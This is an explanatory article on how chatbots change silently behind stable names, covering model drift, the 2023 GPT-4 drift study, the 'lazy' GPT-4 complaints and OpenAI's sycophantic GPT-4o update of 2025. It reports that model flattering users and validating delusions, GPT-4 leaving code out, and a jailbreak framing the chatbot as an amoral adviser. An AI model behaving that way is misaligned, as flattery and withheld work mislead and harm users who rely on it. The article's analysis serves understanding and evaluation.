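# Silent model updates and the shelf life of an AI chatbot's track record

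## What stands behind a chatbot's name

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Among the best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google. Each runs on large language models, which are programs trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. The brand names stay in use for years longer than the models. While keeping the name, the company retrains the model, rewrites its instructions, sends some requests to a different model, changes how the model runs on its computers and eventually retires it. It announces only some of these changes.

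ChatGPT went through nine numbered model releases in under sixteen months, all under the same product name. According to the Apple news site 9to5Mac, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several other models as ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025. GPT-5.1 followed in November and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 by July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date GPT-6 to October 7, and GPT-6.2 was reaching paying users in late November. The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also applied to requests that Apple's assistant Siri passed to ChatGPT, so it affected some people who hadn't opened ChatGPT themselves.

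People decide how far to rely on a chatbot largely from its track record, which is what they know of its past successes and failures. They may know this from months of use or from friends, news stories or published tests. The record is evidence about the system that earned it. If a restaurant changes its cook but keeps its name, a diner who learns of the change will treat last year's good meals as a weaker guide to tonight's. The system behind a chatbot's name can also change, often without users knowing. They therefore have to ask whether the system that earned the record is still the one answering and, if not, how much of the record still counts.

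An outdated reputation can be too bad as well as too good. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 68 percent less common with the new model than with GPT-5.5 Instant. By August, someone who had learned in the spring not to trust ChatGPT with legal details had too low an opinion of it.

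### The path of one message

Suppose a bookkeeper who pays for ChatGPT Plus asks the chatbot in late November 2026 which sales-tax rate applies to a gift basket of food and soap. Several things happen before she sees an answer.

Which model a ChatGPT user gets depends on her plan, her menu choice and the part of the app she has open. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the menu entry "Latest" gives her GPT-6.2 if that update has reached her account. If she had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name some months earlier, she would still be on it. Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer office tasks and for programming, have their own model lists. OpenAI's pages conflict on which model free users get. The October release notes list GPT-6 Luna, while the November help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

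The next component is the router, software that decides which model answers a given request. GPT-5 launched with a router that could choose between a quick answer and slower reasoning, depending on the question. Routing can also depend on how much someone has used the service. If the bookkeeper uses up her allowance for the slower models, ChatGPT may switch her to another model. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced a fallback of this kind, GPT-5.4 mini, that users could not select from the menu.

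Before a user's question, the chosen model receives the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions on matters such as tone and conduct, then the user's saved preferences, the earlier part of the conversation and perhaps the results of a web search. Changing the system prompt changes the answers. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt, according to the company's notes.

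A chatbot's name also covers reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers. ChatGPT's menu offers the levels Instant, Medium, High and, on the more expensive plans, Extra High. The thinking time at each level can change. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on experiments that weigh answer quality against speed, and that thinking time is not comparable between models.

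The model itself starts running only at this point. A tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. The model then uses its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The company set the weights beforehand, first by training the model on general text and then through post-training, which uses examples and reward signals to shape how the model answers. What the bookkeeper types doesn't change the weights, but further training by the company does.

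Safety filters surround the model. They are usually separate classifiers that label a request or an answer as risky or harmless. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 works with real-time checks and may refuse some higher-risk questions about biology and cybersecurity, and that these safeguards sometimes catch legitimate requests.

All of this runs on chips in a data center. Running a model for users is called serving. The provider processes many people's requests in batches, spreads the load over many machines and sometimes stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, which is called quantization. The bookkeeper sees only a few sentences about gift baskets under the heading ChatGPT.

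### Three layers

A provider can change nearly every part of that path without changing the chatbot's name. *Silent Updates* (2026), by Sophia Abraham of Pivotal Research and Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford, sorts the possible changes into three layers according to where they happen.

| Layer | What a provider can change there | An example from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through more post-training, through distillation (training one model to imitate another) or through quantization | OpenAI tunes GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat and keeps its name (August 2026) |
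| System | System prompt, safety classifiers, search and retrieval, tools, routing rules, the computing budget for an answer, the tokenizer | OpenAI rewrites the personality instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant (January 2026) |
| Surface | What differs between the chatbot and the API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model), and switches of model in mid-conversation | ChatGPT moves to another model when a user reaches a limit |

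The layers are not always easy to separate. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but not for Work and Codex. One name then covered two versions inside one app, so the change belongs to the surface layer as much as to the model layer. Abraham and Bucknall's lists omit hardware, apart from quantization. A faulty chip or a new way of grouping requests probably fits best in the system layer, because neither changes the weights.

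The division is useful because most people who hear that a chatbot "has changed" think only of a new model. Rules for AI also focus mostly on the model, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, although many changes happen in the system layer. Users can't easily tell which layer has changed. If the answers the bookkeeper gets turn curt, the cause could be retraining, a new line in the system prompt or a shorter thinking time.

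### Names that move and names that stay

Developers who use these models through an API see two kinds of model name, and the difference matters for any track record. A snapshot is a model version with its own identifier, often a date, that is meant to stay fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* shows that on November 24, 2026, the company moved its alias chat-latest to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and warns that "the underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated." Google tells developers that its "latest" names for Gemini get "hot-swapped" with every new release, with two weeks' notice by email. It says only that its stable names "usually don't change."

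Ordinary users of a chatbot mostly see names of the first kind, which can move from one model to another. "Latest" in ChatGPT's menu works like an alias, and so does "Instant" on the version for companies and universities. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, the model underneath can change as newer ones roll out. Even a numbered name such as GPT-5 refers to a product line with several snapshots. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT tells people which model is active if they ask. That helps, but such a name does not identify the exact version. When Abraham and Bucknall scored providers on disclosure, none of the seven with both a chatbot and an API revealed the exact snapshot behind the chatbot.

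### Silent updates and two kinds of drift

A silent update is a change that affects users' experience of a system and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. This definition, which follows Abraham and Bucknall, depends on disclosure rather than on how much the model changes. Quietly tightening a safety filter is a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same. A full retraining is not, provided the new version's name and date are published.

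Many cases fall between open and silent updates, and the definition does not settle them easily. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut down on teaser phrases such as "If you want…". The dated note described the change, but OpenAI did not rename the model, so someone who sees "GPT-5.3 Instant" in a review from that month cannot tell whether the reviewer used it before or after the update. The update was open on a loose reading of the definition but at least partly silent on a strict one, because the name no longer identifies a single version.

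In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini (2026) of the Technical University of Munich distinguishes two kinds of change, whether or not the provider announces them. Version drift occurs when the model behind a name stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, for instance with new infrastructure, other safety filters or changed default settings. Product drift occurs when the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

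An invented chatbot, Tern, can illustrate version drift and product drift. A translator uses Tern to find inconsistent dates in contracts, and over the winter it catches nearly all of them. Version drift occurs in March, when Tern's maker shortens the default thinking time to cut costs. The weights are the same, but Tern now misses dates in the appendices of long contracts. Product drift occurs in September, when the maker retires the old model and puts a newly trained one behind the same icon. The new model finds the dates again, but it translates a German term for "liability" in a way the translator's clients dislike. The translator did nothing to cause either change, and Tern looked the same throughout.

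Either kind of drift can happen openly or silently. When OpenAI moved people who had chosen "Latest" to GPT-6 in autumn 2026, it announced the product drift publicly. It is hard to tell from outside which kind of drift has occurred. Facchini sent the same prompts to the same dated OpenAI snapshot a year apart and got significantly different results, but still treats "version drift" as an interpretation because outsiders can't inspect what runs behind the identifier.

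Facchini writes about fairness audits, which formally test whether a system treats people differently by traits such as gender or origin, and calls the result of such an audit "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object." The phrase also fits a translator's experience of Tern. Facchini defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period during which it accurately describes what the name returns. This validity is a property of the evidence, but the evidence doesn't show when it has expired, so a glowing review from last winter reads the same after the model it describes is gone.

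### The same question, two answers

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions even when nobody has changed anything, so a strange answer is not necessarily a sign of an update. The main reason is that the software that picks each token usually draws from the model's probabilities with some deliberate randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, the software often picks a less likely token, while at zero it always picks the most likely one.

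At temperature zero, a model should give exactly the same output each time it gets the same prompt, but often it does not. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to two models and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this ratio was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model reached over the API, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which ran on a single chip that Nicholson controlled. A ratio of 0.24 means about seven different answers in 30 runs. At temperature 0.7, both models gave a new answer almost every time, with a ratio of 0.99. Swapping a few words in the prompt for synonyms at temperature zero raised gpt-4o-mini's ratio from 0.24 to 0.57.

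The variation that remains at temperature zero comes largely from serving. Chips round their intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on which other requests share the batch. When two candidate words are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. Nicholson's study is small, and its two models are now old. It counts any difference in wording, even between two correct answers, so it does not measure how often an answer flips from right to wrong.

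A person judging a chatbot can mistake chance variation in its answers for a change in the model. Suppose an unchanged model gets a certain kind of tax question right nine times in ten, and the bookkeeper asks one such question on Monday and another on Friday. There is an 18 percent chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) that one answer will be right and the other wrong, which would look like a decline or an improvement. If she asked a hundred such questions, she could expect about ninety right answers, give or take three or so, and a score of eighty would be good reason to suspect a change. Statistical tests for unannounced changes also rely on many repeated questions.

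Developers can set the temperature to zero and fix the random seed, which reduces variation in the outputs of a single snapshot. As Abraham and Bucknall note, this doesn't guarantee that the same snapshot will still be available next month.

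## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT were convinced that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied that it had degraded the model. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, computer scientists at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared how the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions. GPT-3.5 was the older model that then ran ChatGPT for millions of people. Zou told VentureBeat that users' anecdotes had prompted the work. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the scores don't describe today's ChatGPT. The argument over them has lasted longer because it was about whether a model that starts giving wrong answers has lost an ability or only changed how it responds.

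### Two versions of each model

The comparison was possible because OpenAI offered the March and June versions at the same time. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on June 13 as successors to the March snapshots, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. OpenAI scheduled the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo to move to the new snapshots on June 27. In Facchini's terms this was product drift, and OpenAI announced it. The announcement advertised new features, such as issuing structured commands to other software, but did not list tasks the new versions might do worse. On July 20, days after the paper appeared, OpenAI added that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have dropped. It also kept the March snapshots available until at least June 2024.

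Chen and colleagues sent every question through the API, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness. Their paper's title names ChatGPT, but they did not test the chatbot itself, where OpenAI's own instructions could have altered the answers. They compared two models that already had different names, whereas the repeat tests of 2025 and 2026 used the same fixed model name again months later.

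### Seven tasks, eight tests

The first version of the paper, from July, covered four tasks. The August and October revisions covered seven tasks with eight tests, because mathematics had two. The table uses the October figures and lists March before June.

| Test | Questions | What the percentage counts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Right answers | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
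| How many "happy numbers" are in this range? | 500 | Exactly right counts | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions, such as how to make money illegally | 100 | Questions answered directly | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Questions from opinion polls | 1,506 | Questions answered | 97.6 → 22.1 | 94.3 → 96.7 |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | 7,405 | Exact matches with the right answer | 1.2 → 37.8 | 22.8 → 14.0 |
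| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code that runs as delivered and passes the tests | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
| US medical licensing questions | 340 | Right answers | 86.6 → 82.1 | 54.3 → 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles, written out as grids of numbers | 467 | Exact matches with the right grid | 24.6 → 27.2 | 10.9 → 14.3 |

The two models often moved in opposite directions. GPT-4 fell sharply in mathematics while GPT-3.5 rose, and the opposite happened on the Wikipedia questions. Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. In two of the tests, a lower number isn't a worse result. A model is not supposed to answer the 100 sensitive questions, so GPT-4's fall from 21 answers to 5 was probably what OpenAI wanted. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When the researchers wrapped the same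 100 questions in a well-known jailbreak, a story that casts the chatbot as an amoral adviser, it answered 78 of them in March and 31 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 100 in March and 96 in June.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-4 solved about 12 more of the 467 visual puzzles in June than in March, and correctly answered about 15 fewer of the 340 medical questions. The paper's puzzle results are also inconsistent. According to its text, more than 90 percent of the answers were identical in March and June, but according to its chart, more than 60 percent changed.

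To control for chance, Chen and colleagues repeated the opinion poll with GPT-3.5. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8 percent of answers differed for March and 7.0 percent for June. About 27 percent differed between the March and June versions, roughly four to ten times as many, so most of the shift came from the new version. They report no such control for GPT-4 or for the other tests. It would have helped in interpreting the smaller differences, though the large ones hardly need it.

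Many individual answers can also change while the average score changes little. GPT-4's medical score dropped by only 4.5 points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's score barely moved, even though 27.9 percent of its answers changed. The researchers take this to mean that the June versions corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

### The prime-number test

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, and a composite number has other divisors. One can check by hand whether 17077 is prime by dividing it by every prime up to its square root, about 131, and seeing whether any divides it evenly. The prompt asked GPT-4 whether a given number was prime, told it to think step by step, and asked for a final yes or no in square brackets.

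In July, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this test had fallen from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, which became the headline figure. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, then pointed out a flaw in the test in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). All 500 numbers the researchers had used were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

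If a company replaced a model that always answers yes with one that always answers no, the score on 500 primes would fall from 100 percent to zero, although neither model did any arithmetic and the company removed no ability. A test that also included composite numbers would show that neither model can tell primes from composites. The revised version of the study added 500 composites, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and the researchers published each model version's accuracy on primes and composites separately.

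| Model | Right on 500 primes | Right on 500 composites | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model, always "yes" | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Imaginary model, always "no" | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 840 |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 511 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 74 | 422 | 496 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 434 | 328 | 762 |

The July test covered only the first column, where GPT-4 fell from 488 correct answers to 12, or from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. With the composites included, its accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. In June GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the imaginary model that always answers no, and its accuracy was about what one would get by tossing a coin.

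The March row is harder to interpret. GPT-4 identified 352 of the 500 composites, so it wasn't simply answering yes to everything, but a simple rule could reach about the same 84 percent score, which therefore may not reflect a real ability that GPT-4 later lost. About 67 percent of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so they are easy to recognize as not prime. A program that answered no to these and yes to everything else would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the composites right, or roughly 837 out of 1,000, compared with GPT-4's 840.

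That match doesn't prove that GPT-4 looked only at last digits, but a separate test also suggests this. Narayanan and Kapoor made 500 composites, each by multiplying two primes, and left out any number with a factor below 30 so that no shortcut would work. On these, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They judged all four versions equally bad at the task.

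They also read the step-by-step answers. For 19997, the March version of GPT-4 correctly listed every prime it would have to try, up to 139, and then declared that none of them divides the number, without doing a single division. In an example that Chen and colleagues published, GPT-4 did write out the divisions for 4323, but it stated that 4323 divided by 3 is "1441 with a remainder", when 3 divides it exactly. It made the same mistake with 11, which also divides 4323 exactly, and concluded that the number is prime.

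Outsiders can only guess why the default answer flipped. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the later training data may have contained fewer primes and more composites, which would have changed the model's most likely answer from yes to no.

### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger objection is that the paper's readers had confused capability with behavior. A capability is something a model can do given some suitable prompt, while behavior is what it does in response to the prompt it actually gets. Models acquire most of their capabilities in the long first stage of training, which is so expensive that companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Their behavior depends heavily on post-training, which can bring out or suppress a capability and is cheap enough for companies to repeat often. A model such as GPT-4 would therefore be expected to keep its capabilities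 between March and June while its behavior shifted, and in their view everything in the paper fitted that.

The programming test is their clearest case. The prompt asked for code only. In June GPT-4 put a line of three backquote marks before and after its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly. The answer could not run with the marks included, so it scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study had penalized the newer model for its formatting without checking whether the code was correct.

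In the revised version, Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text and ran the code again. GPT-4's score now rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June, whereas it had originally fallen from 52 to 10 percent. GPT-3.5's score went from 46 to 48 percent. With only 50 problems, GPT-4's gain of nine problems could be partly luck, so I wouldn't say that it became a better programmer, but the results give no sign that it became a worse one.

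The same caution applies to the study's largest improvement, which neither side emphasized. GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent. The researchers ran these questions through LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, which requires every reply to be in a fixed format. In the example they show, GPT-4 found the right answer in March but gave it in the wrong format, so the toolkit returned an error message. Much of the gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better research.

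The distinction between capability and behavior is hard to apply because outsiders can't observe a capability directly. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred from the usual economics of training that GPT-4's capabilities had stayed the same, and OpenAI published nothing that would settle the question. Zou told Fortune (2023) that researchers did not know how the model, its design or its training data had changed. The practical test is whether a different prompt or some cleanup of the output restores the old results. It did for the code, but on the prime-number task there was probably little ability to restore.

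### What survived the revision

The researchers responded to the criticism mostly by improving the study. They added composites, rescored the code, and cited Narayanan and Kapoor for a finding similar to their own about GPT-4's new bias toward "composite". They still argued that the March version had done some real reasoning. To support this, they read GPT-4's steps for eight randomly chosen numbers and found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven cases. Eight is a small sample, and a program that checked only last digits would be right about as often, though it would not produce sensible steps.

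Chen and colleagues' better evidence is that GPT-4 no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to. Telling a model to think step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often improved results in 2023 because a model that writes out intermediate results can use them in the next step. GPT-4's average answer to a question about whether a number was prime shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced that result.

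To measure the effect of the missing steps, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the instruction to work step by step. On the prime-number questions, the instruction raised GPT-4's score from 59.6 to 84.0 percent in March. In June it made almost no difference: GPT-4 scored 51.0 percent without it and 51.1 percent with it.

The objection about the primes doesn't apply to the second mathematics test, because its answer is a count rather than a yes or no. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 becomes 1 + 0 = 1, so 13 is happy. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a range of six to ten numbers. With the step-by-step instruction, it scored 83.6 percent in March and 35.2 percent in June. Without it, the scores were 27.0 and 32.0 percent, so the June version was no worse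 than the March one when neither worked through the steps. In June, GPT-4 answered "one" to about three-quarters of the questions, whatever the range. "One" was the right answer about a third of the time, so always giving it would have scored nearly as well.

This is the paper's most solid finding. When asked, the March version worked through a tedious calculation and usually got it right, while the June version, given the same prompt, guessed. The result is consistent with the model's behavior changing while its capability remained, but it doesn't show that the capability remained, because the researchers did not report trying other ways of asking for the steps. Either way, anyone who used that prompt got less accurate answers from the June version.

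Chen and colleagues proposed that many of the shifts had a common cause, which was that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions. They tested this with four kinds of simple instruction, and GPT-4 followed each kind less often in June than in March. When told to avoid the words "sorry" and "as an AI model", it complied 74 percent of the time in March and 19 percent in June. When told to describe something using only words with a given first or last letter, its success rate fell from 55 to 10 percent, though this test used just 20 prompts. Its success rate at adding brackets to the first letter of every word, already low in March, fell from 13 to 7.5 percent.

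The fourth result is the most dramatic, but I think it deserves the least weight. GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5 percent in March to 0.5 percent in June. In June it still used the brackets but wrote "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]", and the scoring counted the capital letter as a failure. As with the backquote marks, a strict rule turned a trivial change into a near-total collapse in the score. The tests that combined instructions give stronger evidence of a decline. GPT-4 was about as good in June as in March at adding a comma after each word and at removing quotation marks when asked to do one at a time, but it scored 24 points lower when asked to do both at once. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in following instructions.

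The remaining claim is narrower than "GPT-4 got worse" and closer to what the researchers had stressed from the start. Zou told Fortune the main message was that such drifts do happen and that people should keep monitoring the models. Two snapshots three months apart could respond very differently to the same prompt, and nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the direction of the change.

### What it meant for users

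Someone who used GPT-4 to weed out composite numbers in March 2023 would have learned to trust its "no" (not prime) after checking a few dozen of them. In the researchers' data, where half the numbers were prime, GPT-4 answered "no" 361 times that month and was right 352 times, or 97.5 percent. In June it answered "no" 987 times and was right 499 times, or 51 percent. A "no" had become worthless, but it looked the same as before, only shorter. The change would have affected that user whether or not GPT-4 had ever been able to test for primes, which is disputed.

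Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a change in behavior can hurt users even when the model keeps the underlying ability, because users spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work and those prompts may stop working. The problem can be worse for developers. A program that passes GPT-4's code straight to the next step fails on the backquote marks around the code, since no person is there to delete them. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built tools on GPT, described the experience to Scientific American as coming to trust a behavior that then changes without one's knowledge.

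The distinction between behavior and capability matters more when users try to recover the old results. If only the behavior has changed, a new prompt may restore them, and a user who gives up on the model loses something useful. If the capability is gone, no prompt will help and the user needs a different model. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor described the GPT-4 case as one where people needed slightly different prompts. GPT-4's track record in March depended on a particular way of prompting it and a particular use of its answers as well as on the model itself, so an update could make the results worse even if the model had improved by some other measure.

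Willison (2023), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, thought GPT-4's perceived decline was more likely due to people noticing more flaws once the novelty had worn off. But he criticized the missing release notes, asking how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. Without those notes, it is hard to rule out his explanation.

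### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

That winter users complained again, this time that GPT-4 gave incomplete answers, especially to requests for code. By then OpenAI had introduced a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. On December 8, 2023, the company's ChatGPT account on X, ChatGPTapp (2023), acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It said that OpenAI had not updated the model since November 11, that the laziness was not intentional, and that the company was looking into a fix.

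Many people found this baffling, since a model whose weights stay the same cannot grow lazy by itself. In a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, OpenAI explained that it had not meant the model had changed itself. It wrote that differences in behavior could be subtle and might affect only some prompts, so customers and employees could take a long time to notice them. By this account, people were only now noticing the effects of an older update. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* also reports OpenAI's statement that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models with quite different personalities and refusal habits.

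OpenAI's statement covered the model but not the other parts of the system that affect what users see, such as the system prompt. A rise in complaints also doesn't show when an update happened. Users talk to one another, and once they were calling the model "lazy", they had a reason to count every short answer.

The best outside evidence came from Aider, a coding tool that runs on language models. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a test of 89 tasks in which the model had to reorganize existing Python code, chosen because they tended to make it leave code out. With the tool's usual instructions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20 percent, and in 12 of the tasks it wrote a comment like "add logic here" in place of the code. When Aider asked for the same edits in a different standard format, the score rose sharply and such comments appeared in about a third as many tasks. The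 model had therefore been able to write the missing code, at least in many of these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn the same distinction in July between what a model can do and what it does in response to a particular prompt.

OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo on January 25, 2024. According to CIO Dive, the company said the update was intended to reduce "laziness" and complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. A few days later, chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Some programmers disagreed. A post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, cited a new run of Aider's test in which the January model did worse than the model it was meant to fix.

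## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when that made its answers less accurate. OpenAI then published a detailed account of how it had trained the update, tested it and decided to release it, whereas outsiders could only guess why the older GPT-4 had changed in 2023.

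Examples appeared online within days. VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit post in which a user jokingly proposed a business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the chatbot praised the user's clarity and self-trust. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

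### What OpenAI told users

Users could not have learned this from OpenAI's release note of April 25, 2025. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had become better at solving science and math problems and at deciding when to save memories, the facts about a user that ChatGPT carries into later conversations. It also reported "subtle changes to the way it responds", which it said made the model take more initiative and steer conversations better. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality." Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, and that developers could not yet use the new version through the API. Researchers therefore had no easy way to compare the old and new versions as Chen and colleagues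 had done with GPT-4.

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI's notes list five earlier updates, on August 12, September 3 and November 20, 2024, and on January 29 and March 27, 2025. Most of the entries mention only improvements. OpenAI began the August entry with "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it could not tell users exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. The model used more emojis after the January update and fewer after the March one. Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the March release notes amounted to a single tweet, though OpenAI's notes now have a longer entry for that date.

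Like the GPT-5.3 Instant update of March 2026, this update was partly silent, and in both cases OpenAI's note left out the most important change. The company later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle change, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's post. More importantly, it also conceded that the notes had contained too little information.

### How OpenAI builds an update

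To make an update, OpenAI's engineers try many small adjustments to post-training, often testing each one separately, and combine them into a single candidate model.

Post-training has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Over many prompts, small preferences in the scoring become consistent patterns in the model's answers.

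The ratings combine several weighted reward signals. OpenAI's examples are whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. Changing the weights can change which answer is rated highest.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A user asks whether a weak business plan is good, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second signal, which measures how much users like an answer, gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Each answer's total rating is the weighted sum of its two scores.

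| Weight on the main signal | Weight on users' approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Suppose two engineers each propose a change that moves 0.2 of the weight toward approval. If they test their changes separately, each gets the middle row, where the candid answer still scores comfortably higher. When OpenAI combines the changes, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

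According to OpenAI, the April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

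OpenAI called this an early assessment, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with other evidence. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI mentioned thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. In the May account, it called them an additional signal in this update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's two accounts can both be true if it had previously used the ratings in some other part of training.

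A bigger problem is that the flattery had started before April. On the Sunday after the release, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic, BGR reported. That would include the March update. A signal that OpenAI added in April may explain why the flattery became so extreme, but not why it started.

### Why the tests passed

OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways before release. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, which OpenAI uses as a stand-in for how useful the model will be. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it feels. Safety evaluations can block a release, but in 2025 they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for false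 statements and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to stop a launch. In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage.

Offline evaluations of the April candidate generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

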